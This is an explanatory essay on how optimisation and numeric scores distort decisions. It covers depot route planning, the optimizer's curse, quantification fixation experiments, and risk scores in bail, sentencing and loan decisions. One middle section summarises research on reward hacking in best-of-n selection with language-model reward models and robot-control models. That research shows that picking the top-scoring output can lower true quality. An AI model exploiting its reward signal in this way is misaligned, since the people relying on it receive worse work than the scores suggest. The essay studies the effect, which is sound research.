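So far the software has had the exact length of every route. In practice it uses forecasts of distances and delays, and some forecasts are too optimistic. The plan with the best forecast is more likely than most to have an overly optimistic one. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and gave a simple example. Three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate is unbiased, with a normal error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

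The same arithmetic gives an expected disappointment of 1.54 for ten equally good plans and 3.85 for 10,000. Real plans differ in quality, which reduces the disappointment. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some of their simulated figures but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) expresses the same idea through the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of a selected trait will carry over to the offspring:

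R = h²S.

Here S is the margin by which the chosen option appears to beat the average, h² is the share of the measured variation that is real, and R is the margin to expect in practice. If half of the variation in forecast distance is real and the top plan looks 40 km shorter than average, the manager should expect it to be 20 km shorter.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which the analyst moves each estimate towards the value that seemed likely before the calculation, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. This corrects the exaggerated forecast but does not directly improve fairness, because a more accurate estimate of distance still measures only distance. If all the forecasts are equally noisy and have the same prior expectation, the correction doesn't change the ranking.

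Correcting the forecast can still help a manager who is weighing the figures against something else. A manager might accept a plan that is hard on the newest driver if it saves 40 km, but refuse it if it saves only 20. Only the measured benefit is exaggerated, so an uncorrected forecast makes sacrificing an unmeasured goal look more worthwhile than it is.

### When early gains turn into losses

In the depot model, more search either always helps or always hurts. Experience suggests instead that the first improvements remove waste and later ones cut into something people need. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, produced this pattern with a model in which goals compete for limited resources. The person cares about several attributes, but the software's objective includes only some of them. They proved that if the software reaches a stable optimum, every attribute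 missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but the objective includes only the first two. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. Suppose the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the software shifts resources towards the first two, the total climbs to 20, when all four stand at 5. If it continues until revenue and engagement peak at about 7.1 each, the other two fall to 0 and the total drops to 14.1, although the objective has improved throughout.

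Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identified when such a loss is certain. Loosely, pushing any attribute far enough must become impossible or not worth what is given up for it, and at least one attribute missing from the formula must be able to fall far enough to matter. The second condition suggests why a floor can be valuable. A legal minimum for rest breaks limits how much rest the search can remove, even though rest is still missing from the depot's formula.

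In their model, optimisation can keep producing real gains if the person keeps revising the objective to cover whatever has become most pressing, and if the software uses resources efficiently and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. That last condition may fail at a depot where nobody has revisited the formula for a year, even though the manager approves a plan every morning.

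The depot's rule is also used with language models, where it is called best-of-n. Software generates n answers, scores each with a reward model (a program trained to predict how good an answer is) and returns the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

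Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show what decides between them. Rank all the options by score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let T(u) be the average true value of options at rank u. The expected true value of the winner among n is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ T(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, about half of its weight lies in the top 1% of the ranking. The result of an intense search therefore depends almost entirely on how reliable the score is for the top-ranked options, and searching harder can lower true value only if T falls somewhere along the ranking. The value curve changes direction no more often than T does, but it can do so more than once. In simulations where the score's errors were largest for the worst options, choosing the highest-scoring of n options could give a lower true value than choosing at random,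 even when the score ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

Gui and colleagues then looked for the problem in real data, using 13 reward models to rank public collections of answers to five kinds of task with checkable solutions. The top-scoring eighth of the answers was better than the pool as a whole in 59 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, but worse in the other six, which all involved writing code. With one reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers instead of taking a single answer lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

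That is fairly reassuring about reward models, but less so about depots. A reward model is meant to predict whether the whole answer is right, so its errors come from measuring that goal badly, whereas the depot's formula leaves fairness out altogether. Gui and colleagues also caution that a test with 32 answers can't rule out a downturn in a larger search. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in robot control, larger searches increasingly favoured actions with over-optimistic scores. Choosing at random among several high scorers, instead of always taking the top one, helped only modestly.

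A depot could run a similar check without any theory by asking experienced drivers to judge a mix of ordinary and top-scoring plans with the scores hidden. If the drivers consistently rated the top-scoring plans worse than the ordinary ones, the firm would have reason to search less or change the formula. Their opinions would be a rougher standard than whether a program runs or fails.

### The judgement the model takes for granted

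Real planning software usually improves a plan step by step instead of drawing plans at random, and this can reach extremes that 10,000 random draws would almost never contain. Normal distributions and a constant ρ are also simplifying assumptions, and the work on turning points gives good reason to doubt the constant ρ in particular.

The most generous assumption is that the manager weighs up to a hundred plans by their true value without tiring or losing sight of fairness. With w = 3, that manager gets 5.2 from the shortlist of 100, while one who looks only at the scores takes the top plan and gets −1.93. Modest errors make little difference. A manager who gave fairness a third of its proper weight would still get about 5.0, because the scores on the shortlist are so close that fairness would still decide most of the comparisons. The shortlist loses most of its benefit only if the manager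 nearly ignores fairness, and experiments with real people are needed to find out whether seeing figures on a screen can lead them to do that.

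## How numbers on a screen change what people choose

The depot manager's screen shows distances and late deliveries, but the manager has to remember who gets the tower blocks. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people choose differently when one attribute appears as a number and another doesn't, even though the facts are the same. The researchers ran 21 experiments with over 23,000 participants and preregistered them all, recording their predictions and analyses in advance. In 20 of the experiments, people's choices shifted towards whichever option was better on the numeric attribute, an effect the researchers call quantification fixation. The remaining experiment tested a rival explanation.

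### The same facts in different formats

In the hotel experiment, 1,000 people chose between Hotel Luxe, which cost $400 a night and had five stars, and Hotel Milton, which cost $100 and had three. Half of them saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as a row of stars. The other half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as a row of cash symbols. Everyone knew that prices ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, so the pictures were easy to translate. When the ratings were shown as numbers, 51.6% of people chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% when the prices were shown as numbers. Taken at face value, these results mean that at least 18.6% of people would have chosen differently if the formats had been swapped.

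The same design produced gaps in many other choices. The last row below comes from *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”*, which covers 13 of the experiments.

| Choice | Option counted | Share choosing it when its strong point was numeric | Share choosing it when its weak point was numeric | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rated, dearer | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
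| Summer intern | Better at management, worse at calculus | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Conference site | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Paid hiring | Better at maths, worse at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Charity, in person | Better on finance, worse on culture | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Charity, national sample | Better on finance, worse on culture | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |
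| Used car | Better condition, less safe | 62.8% | 23.6% | 39.2 |

Misreading the pictures could help explain the result of the national charity experiment. The typical participant read a bar filled to 96% as 93%, and one filled to 93% as 90%, so the bars made the differences between charities look a little smaller than they were. Misreading can't explain the conference result, because the non-numeric scores there were words such as "excellent" and "moderate", and participants had a key in front of them showing that excellent meant 5 and moderate meant 3.

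In another version of the conference choice, the researchers first asked some participants whether the difference between two numbers was larger than, smaller than or equal to the difference between two bars. About 78% correctly answered that the differences were equal. Making this comparison didn't noticeably reduce quantification fixation.

### Which format distorts the choice?

To find out which format distorted people's choices, Chang and colleagues added two baselines to an experiment about promotion. They asked 2,000 people to imagine managing two software engineers and promoting one. The first engineer had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying with the firm. The second had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. Four groups saw these chances in different formats, again with a key that linked the words to the numbers.

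| What appeared as a number | Share promoting the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Neither attribute | 32.7% |
| Both attributes | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

People made similar choices whether they saw everything in words or everything in numbers, and the 4.8-point difference between those groups could easily be chance. When people saw a mix of words and numbers, their choices shifted away from those of both groups, in a direction that depended on which attribute had the numbers.

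This is good evidence of distortion as the opening section defined it, but it isn't a complete test, because nobody later showed the participants their choices and asked which ones they stood by. In an experiment on proposals for a new park, Chang and colleagues made people look at the options for at least ten seconds before choosing. The gap was still 27.6 points, though ten seconds is much less than the quiet hour the depot manager might need.

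The promotion results also suggest that people don't ignore an attribute just because it is described in words. When only the chance of advancing was given as a number, most people still promoted the engineer who was more likely to stay. This is relevant to the depot model, in which a manager who gave fairness a third of its proper weight still did well with a shortlist of 100 plans. We can't work out the exact weight people gave each attribute from the shares in these experiments, but the shares seem more consistent with people giving numbers too much weight than with people ignoring everything else.

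### Choices with real money

Quantification fixation persisted even when participants had money at stake, although the gap of 12 points was one of the smaller ones. In the paid hiring experiment, each participant hired a real online worker and earned five cents for every trivia question the worker had answered correctly. Participants saw two candidates' scores in a maths game and an angles game, with the scores for one game shown as numbers and those for the other as bars.

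The maths scores predicted trivia performance better than the angles scores did. Participants who saw the angles scores as numbers therefore hired worse candidates on average, and earned 6% less than those who saw the maths scores as numbers. So quantification fixation can help if the analyst happens to have quantified what matters most.

The charity experiments involved real donations of one dollar. Chang and colleagues ran one of them in person with 701 people at two university laboratories and a Chicago storefront, so the effect isn't confined to online surveys. They also advertised on Facebook and Instagram, inviting people who didn't know they were in an experiment to vote on which of two charities should receive $1,000. The researchers wanted 1,000 voters but got 236. The charity with the better finance score won 48.3% of votes when that score was numeric and 35.6% when it wasn't. The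 gap was about the usual size, but it could be due to chance in such a small sample (p = 0.065).

### Why people give numbers more weight

Chang and colleagues attribute most of this to comparison fluency, which they define as how easy it is, and feels, to use information to judge differences. A manager can easily subtract 430 from 440, but has to think harder to decide how much worse it is for the newest driver to get all the tower blocks than for six drivers to take turns. According to this explanation, people notice differences more when they can judge them easily, and then rely more on the attributes that differ noticeably.

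Other research supports parts of this account. Participants in *How do we estimate magnitudes?* compared quantities correctly about 97% of the time when they saw numerals and about 86% of the time when they saw dots, so numerals don't just feel easier to compare but also lead to fewer mistakes. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models how hard it is to compare options that are better in some ways and worse in others. Its measure of difficulty predicts people's mistakes, how uncertain they feel and how long they take. The paper doesn't compare numbers with words, though.

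The idea extends the theory of evaluability, which the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee proposed in 1996 to explain why people's preference between two options can reverse when they see each option alone instead of side by side. An attribute is evaluable if people have enough reference information to judge whether its value is good or bad. A new depot manager who sees only "430 km" can't tell whether that is a good plan, but can once "400 km" and "470 km" appear beside it.

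Hsee and Zhang later identified three influences on evaluability: whether people see the options together, what they know about the range of possible values, and whether they have an innate sense of the scale, as they do with temperature. Chang and colleagues kept all three the same across formats and still found quantification fixation. They therefore propose comparison fluency as a fourth influence.

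Numbers can affect choices even when people see only one option. In a version of the hotel experiment where each person saw a single hotel and decided whether to book it, 72.4% booked Hotel Luxe when its rating was numeric, compared with 40.2% when its price was numeric. For Hotel Milton, the format made no clear difference.

### How well the explanation holds up

If people overweight numbers because numbers are easy to compare, they should do so less when the numbers are harder to compare. Chang and colleagues tested this with 2,000 people, who voted on two park proposals. One proposal scored 75 out of 100 for benefit to the community and 25 for efficiency, and the other had the reverse. Some participants saw the numeric scores as 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values as 51/68 and 23/92.

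With the easy numbers, the more beneficial park won 84.1% of votes when benefit was numeric and 75.0% when efficiency was. With the awkward numbers, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%. The numeric attribute's 9.1-point advantage became a 5.7-point disadvantage. This is a small reversal, although the paper describes it as a weakening. People may have turned to the bars because the fractions were hard to work with.

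In a repeat with scores of 90 and 75, the gap shrank much less. It fell from about 34 points with easy numbers to about 25 with awkward ones, based on the regression in the supplementary materials. Ease of comparison evidently matters, but most of the effect in that experiment remained when the numbers were awkward.

Participants' own ratings also suggest that ease of use explains part of the effect. In two experiments, Chang and colleagues asked people how easy the information was to use and how comfortable and confident they felt using it. Differences in these ratings statistically accounted for about 14% of the effect in one experiment and 18% in the other. People gave the ratings after they had chosen, so some may have been justifying their choice. Three survey questions are also a crude measure of ease, so the true share could be larger. Chang and colleagues expect quantification fixation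 to have several causes.

In the national sample, people who felt more comfortable with numbers showed more quantification fixation, by about ten points for each step on a six-point comfort scale. Their scores on a test of numerical ability made no clear difference. If the same is true at work, managers who are comfortable with numbers may be more susceptible, and they may also be more likely to run planning software.

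### Do numbers signal importance?

A more charitable explanation is that people reasonably give an attribute more weight because, if somebody took the trouble to measure it, it may matter.

Chang and colleagues tested the signalling explanation with 500 people and a choice of restaurants. Participants saw a sample listing that gave either cost or travel time as a number, with the actual values blanked out, and reported which attribute mattered more to them. Cost mattered more to 72.4% of people when cost was numeric and to 76.4% when travel time was. The difference is small, and the signalling explanation predicts a difference in the opposite direction. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of listing, switching the formats had shifted choices between two restaurants by 26 percentage points.

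This is fairly convincing for restaurants, where most people already know how much they care about the price, but less so for workplaces. An employee who sees the firm's own performance measure on a screen every morning may well infer that the boss cares about it, and will often be right. The depot manager whose bonus depends on cost per parcel has good reason to treat distance as important, however it is displayed. In field studies of real tools, it will therefore be hard to distinguish quantification fixation from a sensible inference about what the employer wants.

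Some other explanations had less support. People remembered numeric values only slightly better than pictures, and the difference in memory didn't predict what they chose. Replacing exact figures with ranges, such as $25 to $45 for a meal instead of $35, left the effect intact, so it doesn't seem to depend on numbers looking precise. Chang and colleagues leave open whether people trust numbers more.

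### From two options to hundreds

These experiments are simpler than the depot. People usually chose between two options with two attributes each. Most participants were online workers who earned about 32 cents for a two-minute survey, and they had no colleagues to answer to. No software had generated or ranked the options.

Another difference is that the attribute shown in words or pictures always had an exact value behind it, which the researchers had displayed another way. Fairness between drivers has no such value, so managers might neglect it more than participants neglected a row of stars. They might also neglect it less, since Chang and colleagues suggest that people may avoid relying on numbers when putting a figure on something feels distasteful, as in some moral decisions.

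Real tools also show many more options than the experiments by Chang and colleagues. Privacy International (2026) tested Manatal, hiring software that lets an employer open a list of recommended candidates, each with a percentage match score. None of the experiments used a list like this, so its likely effects have to be inferred from how people compare options.

Two plans require only one comparison on each attribute, but 200 plans form 19,900 possible pairs. Software can sort all 200 plans by distance at once, while the manager would have to read every plan to compare them for fairness. The advantage of measured attributes should therefore grow with the length of the list. A busy manager would probably sort by distance, look at the first ten plans and consider fairness only among those. In the depot model, a manager who cared strongly about fairness did worse that way than by choosing carefully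 among ten random plans.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) discusses the screening of new business ideas and cites earlier research showing that organisations with more suggestions than they can handle fall back on shortcuts. This supports the inference about busy managers, but it doesn't show that they use a numeric score as their shortcut.

A long list could also reduce the effect. The plans near the top will have almost identical distances, and a manager who sees 430 km and 431 km has little reason to choose between them on distance. If people respond to the size of differences, they would probably pay more attention to fairness here.

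The park experiments offer little support for this hope. The gap was 9.1 points when the scores differed by 50 points, and 27.6 points when they differed by 15 in the version that forced people to wait. Both samples came from the same online marketplace, but the experiments differed in other ways, including the design of the bars, and neither tested scores as close as 430 and 431. A researcher could settle much of this by giving planners 2, 20 or 200 plans and varying only which attributes have numbers.

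### AI scores and professional users

As of late 2026, no independent team seems to have published a direct replication of quantification fixation, and no one seems to have run the original design with AI-generated scores or professional participants. Researchers have studied related questions in several field experiments.

Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. About 70,000 people applied. Human recruiters then made the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test. After AI-led interviews, they scored applicants' interview performance higher but gave the test more weight. They may have shifted towards the attribute that was easier to compare. But they may also have trusted an interview less when no colleague had conducted it, and they scored the interviews too, so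 the study doesn't cleanly compare the influence of numbers with that of words. An earlier abstract of the study reports that AI-led interviews raised 30-day retention by 17%, which doesn't suggest that the recruiters were choosing badly.

Lane and colleagues asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to judge 48 entries in a global health competition. Some had no AI help, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Participants with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, participants followed the AI's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and experts were about as susceptible as community screeners.

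That result complicates any simple rule that numbers influence people more than words do. A fluent paragraph can also shift people's judgement, and here it did so on criteria that are hard to measure. But the recommendation was pass-or-fail rather than a score, and the rationale argued for a conclusion, whereas the words in the promotion experiment only described a fact. The experts were staff, sponsors, reviewers and others connected with the competition's organiser, so the finding may not extend to all specialists.

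An AI match score differs from a hotel price because it is supposed to sum up the whole candidate. A recruiter who relies on it may be following advice as well as favouring a number. Researchers measure the influence of advice by how far people move towards it:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement).

If a recruiter first rates a candidate at 50, the software gives 80 and the recruiter settles on 59, the weight given to the advice is 9/30, or 0.3. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which studies AI advice in pathology, cites earlier research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice. This influence is quite modest, but the measure requires people to form their own judgement before they see the advice. A recruiter who opens a list of match scores may see the 80 before reading any of the application.

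## How a risk score changes the decision it was meant to inform

A match score can change a recruiter's estimate of a candidate, for example from 50 to 59. It can also affect the separate decision of whether to hire that candidate. Researchers have studied this second effect mostly in American courts, where many judges see a risk score when they decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home.

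Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, distinguish between predicting a risk and deciding what to do about it. Anyone can check a prediction against what happens later, such as whether the defendant missed a court date, but this can't settle whether a bail decision was right, because the judge also has to protect the defendant's liberty, family life and chance to prepare a defence. Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 40% chance of being rearrested and still disagree about release without either being wrong about the facts.

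A simple rule shows how much of the decision the score covers. Let p₀ be the chance of a new crime if the judge releases the defendant without bail, and p₁ the chance if the judge demands cash bail. Let C be the harm a new crime would do, and H the harm that bail does to the defendant and the family. A judge who weighed only these would demand bail if

C(p₀ − p₁) > H.

A risk score estimates the probability that a defendant will cause harm if released without bail. Suppose that probability is 0.4, bail would lower it to 0.1, and the harm is given a value of 1. Bail then prevents an expected harm of 0.3. A judge who puts the harm done by bail itself at 0.2 will demand bail, and one who puts it at 0.35 won't.

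Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, criticise risk scores for leaving out p₁ as well. Bail might stop one defendant from committing a crime, make no difference to a second and be counterproductive for a third, and all three could have the same score. But the usual case for risk scores assumes only that a better estimate of p₀ does not change the judge's view of C and H. Green and Chen set out to test that assumption.

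### Why comparing decisions isn't enough

Green and Chen describe two earlier experiments that compared people's decisions with and without a risk score. In one, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one when they saw a risk assessment. In the other, 340 judges who saw a risk assessment became more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one.

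Both results have two possible explanations, and the decisions would look the same under either. The score may have changed how risky people thought each defendant was, as it was meant to. Or it may have made them give more weight to risk and less to everything else.

The two effects can also cancel out. If lenders who see a score conclude that applicants are much safer than they had thought, but also become more cautious, approvals may hardly change. A before-and-after comparison of approvals would then suggest that the score had no effect.

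### The experiment

To separate the two effects, Green and Chen needed to know how risky each person seemed to the participants making the decisions. Asking the deciders to estimate risk would have drawn their attention to it, which the score might also do. So they had some participants predict risk and others make the decisions.

Green and Chen recruited online workers in the United States and analysed the results for 2,140 of them. About half considered criminal defendants and the rest applications for government home-improvement loans. The loans had competing goals too, since the government wants to avoid defaults but also to help low-income people whom banks turn down. Green and Chen trained one model on records of 47,141 defendants and another on 45,218 loans, then drew 300 real cases from each set.

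Within each setting, a quarter of participants estimated the risk for 40 people, and the rest made a yes-or-no decision about each of 30 people. Half of each group also saw the model's prediction, rounded to the nearest 10%, without a recommendation. For each defendant or applicant, Green and Chen averaged the participants' risk estimates, separately for those who had seen the score and those who hadn't. They treated these averages as the risk perceived by the participants who made decisions.

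They then fitted an equation that, leaving aside adjustments for repeated answers, has the form

log-odds of a refusal = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × risk × shown,

where a refusal means detaining the defendant or rejecting the loan, "risk" is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and "shown" is 1 if the participant saw the score and 0 otherwise. If the score changes only people's predictions, c and d should both be zero, because two people who perceive the same risk should be equally likely to refuse.

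The scores raised the average quality of predictions from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But in each setting, at least one of c and d was not zero.

For defendants, c was −1.14 and d was 0.27, so participants who saw the score responded more strongly to differences in risk. The two terms cancel at a perceived risk of about 42%, so the score made detention less likely below that level and more likely above it. The chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and rose by 8.7 points at 60%.

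For loans, c was 0.74 and d was close to zero. Participants who saw the score were more cautious at almost every level of risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and 18.8% with it.

### What the 1.9% and 8.3% mean

In Green and Chen's simulations, the shift in the weight on risk raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percentage points and reduced government aid by 8.3 percentage points (written as "1.9%" and "8.3%" in their abstract). They used their fitted equations to simulate decisions on more than 4,000 defendants and applicants, first as if the score had changed only predictions, and then as if it had also changed the weight on risk.

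| Simulated result | Score changes predictions only | Score also changes the weight on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Black and white detention rates | 5.6 points | 7.5 points |
| Detention decisions that matched the outcome | 57.7% | 60.4% |
| Defendants detained needlessly (false positive rate) | 27.4% | 24.2% |
| Loan applications rejected | 14.9% | 23.2% |
| Loan decisions that matched the outcome | 75.6% | 70.7% |
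| Sound borrowers rejected (false positive rate) | 11.5% | 18.1% |

Detention fell by 3.0 points for Black defendants and by 4.9 points for white defendants, which widened the racial gap by about a third. People could welcome this result or object to it, depending on whether they care more about how many people are in jail or about equal treatment.

Introducing the score raised the simulated loan rejection rate by only one point, from 22.2%. Participants had been overestimating the risk of default, so better predictions alone would have cut the rate to 14.9%, but their extra caution cancelled that benefit. The 8.3-point figure measures the effect of that caution on applicants, not the full effect of introducing the score.

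### How far to trust the estimate

The method assumes that the deciders perceived the same risks as the predictors, and there is some reason to doubt this for the loans. Seeing the score lowered the predictors' average estimate by 14.2 points. With b at 0.60, that drop should have reduced the log-odds of rejection by about 0.85, and the estimated increase in caution almost exactly offsets that reduction. Deciders who ignored the score would have produced the same pattern, since their decisions would not have changed while the predictors' estimates fell. The predictors also had more reason to follow the score, because they could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy.

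The decision-makers can't have ignored the score completely, because applicants whose perceived risk fell further tended to get better decisions. But if they only partly accepted the score, some of their apparent caution was disbelief in it.

The result for defendants has a different weakness. If the score made people agree more about each defendant, the average estimate would have been closer to each person's own, and decisions would have followed the average more closely even if nobody had changed the weight they gave to risk. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that the score merely made people more confident in their estimates.

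None of the participants was a judge or a loan officer, and their decisions did not send anyone to jail. Green and Chen acknowledge this and argue that such experiments are useful for finding problems before a government adopts a tool. They also cite research in which judges showed many of the same biases as laypeople.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky introduced a risk tool for bail decisions as a reform. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) summarises research by Alex Albright, who found that the tool widened racial disparities and didn't increase releases overall. Judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) adds that judges in whiter counties followed the tool's recommendations more often, which contributed to the gap.

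The disparity in Kentucky grew partly because judges departed from the score, whereas in Green and Chen's simulation it grew because people gave risk more weight. Later work by Albright, which isolated the effect of the recommendations, is a closer parallel to the simulation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) reports that Albright found the recommendations changed judges' risk preferences, the kind of shift Green and Chen were looking for.

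In Virginia, judges see a risk score when they sentence people for some felonies. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and public safety didn't improve as hoped.

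A low score often failed to keep people out of prison. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found that in 2016 only 42% of the Virginia offenders whose low scores qualified them for an alternative sentence received one. Most judges surveyed reported that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison, which a score cannot change. Some judges also dismissed the tool. One reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics."

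A score's influence can also fade. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges used the scores less over time. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites earlier work by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then fell equally sharply as administrators' support for the tool declined.

### Two trials of the Public Safety Assessment

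The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk tool that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to produce one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. A local formula then turns these into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that this formula also reflects the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour. A judge who follows the recommendation therefore adopts someone else's judgement about how much risk is acceptable, along with an estimate of the risk itself.

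In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues report what they believe was the first randomised trial of such a tool in a real court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in even-numbered cases and withheld it in odd-numbered ones. In interim data on 1,891 cases, the judge released 74.4% of defendants without cash bail with the PSA and 74.8% without it.

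An average of nearly zero can hide shifts in opposite directions, as it could in the loans experiment. The researchers found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. These figures cover only the first 12 months of a trial that ran for about 30 months. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole trial.

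*Triage Score* analyses the second trial, in Utah, where the PSA made a clear difference. Across 9,855 cases, judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they hadn't seen the PSA and 23.6% when they had. Nearly all the increase was among defendants whom the PSA recommended releasing, for whom the rate rose from about 20% to 28%. For the others, it stayed at about 15%.

Differences between the two courts may explain the contrast. In Dane County the judge held a hearing, where lawyers could add information about the defendant's job and family. In Utah the judges decided from a short file without hearing from anyone, so the PSA made up more of what they knew. Utah's judges had also been much stricter than the PSA recommended, so it could change more of their decisions.

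Utah is a counterexample to the idea that risk scores must make judges neglect defendants' liberty, and Mecklenburg County in North Carolina may be another. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* describes a study of more than 60,000 people. After the county adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), releases rose and new crime did not. But Arnold Ventures paid for the PSA's development, and the county changed other policies at the same time.

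Neither trial can show why judges did or didn't change their decisions. The researchers randomised who saw the PSA, but nobody asked the judges how risky they thought each defendant was. More releases in Utah could mean that the PSA lowered the judges' estimates of risk, or that a recommendation protected them from blame for releases they already wanted to make.

### Judges who ignore scores and judges who cite them

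Pennsylvania's judges mostly ignored the sentencing tool that their state introduced in 2020. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials, who called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". Pruss attributes this more to organisational factors than to distrust of algorithms, because even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked the tool. After years of criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed so much from it that judges saw a box instead of a score. The box read "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk defendants and "NA" for everyone else. We therefore can't learn much from Pennsylvania about how judges respond to a visible number.

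Other judges use scores selectively. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and found that they invoked risk scores to justify punitive decisions, which helped them handle heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. If a judge has already decided to detain someone and then cites a high score, the score makes the decision harder for the defendant to contest and makes it look more objective than it was, but it hasn't distorted the judge's view of the case.

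When judges think aloud, the risk score often seems to matter less to them than the facts behind it. In the interviews for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), judges looked first at the charge and whether violence was involved. They then skimmed the risk factors for anything odd and moved on to the release recommendation. But people don't always know what influences them, so a judge who reports only glancing at the score may still have responded to it.

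### Experiments with practitioners

*Risk Perception and Risk Communication* tested 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers on invented cases. Some saw a single risk figure of 30%, 40% or 50%, and others saw a range from 30% to 50%. The presentation made no significant difference to their decisions. Rodriguez, the lead author, reports that participants explained their choices mainly by citing the facts of the case, the defendant's criminal history and ties to the community, and their own sense of the risk, and seldom mentioned the figure itself.

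Everyone in that study saw an estimate, so it can't show what happens when a court introduces one. It also doesn't contradict the experiments on quantification fixation. Both versions expressed the risk as a number, so any advantage this gave risk over liberty was the same in both.

*Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias* reports a similar experiment with 246 court practitioners, who also responded the same way whether they saw probabilities or frequencies. Practitioners were more likely to attach conditions to a white defendant's release when the risk was high, but for Black defendants the level of risk made no clear difference.

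The largest experiment with professionals took place in the admissions office of a selective American university. Lee and colleagues built two models that were about equally accurate at predicting admission but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

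Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would have improved their chances by roughly a quarter. The university told its officers to treat the score as a rough signal of which files deserved attention, and never used it as a cut-off. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the officers were catching the models' errors, and they cite Green's critique of policies that rely on human oversight.

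This is good evidence that experienced staff with time and discretion don't necessarily change their decisions when a score rises or falls. It doesn't answer Green and Chen's question, because every officer saw a score for every applicant. If the presence of scores had led officers to give more weight to grades and less to character, both groups would have shifted, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

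### When following the score corrects a mistake

There is a strong case that people should give risk scores more weight than they do. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgement with simple statistical rules and found that the rules usually predicted at least as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical models outperformed human experts at prediction. Unlike a tired or hurried expert, a rule treats the same facts the same way every time.

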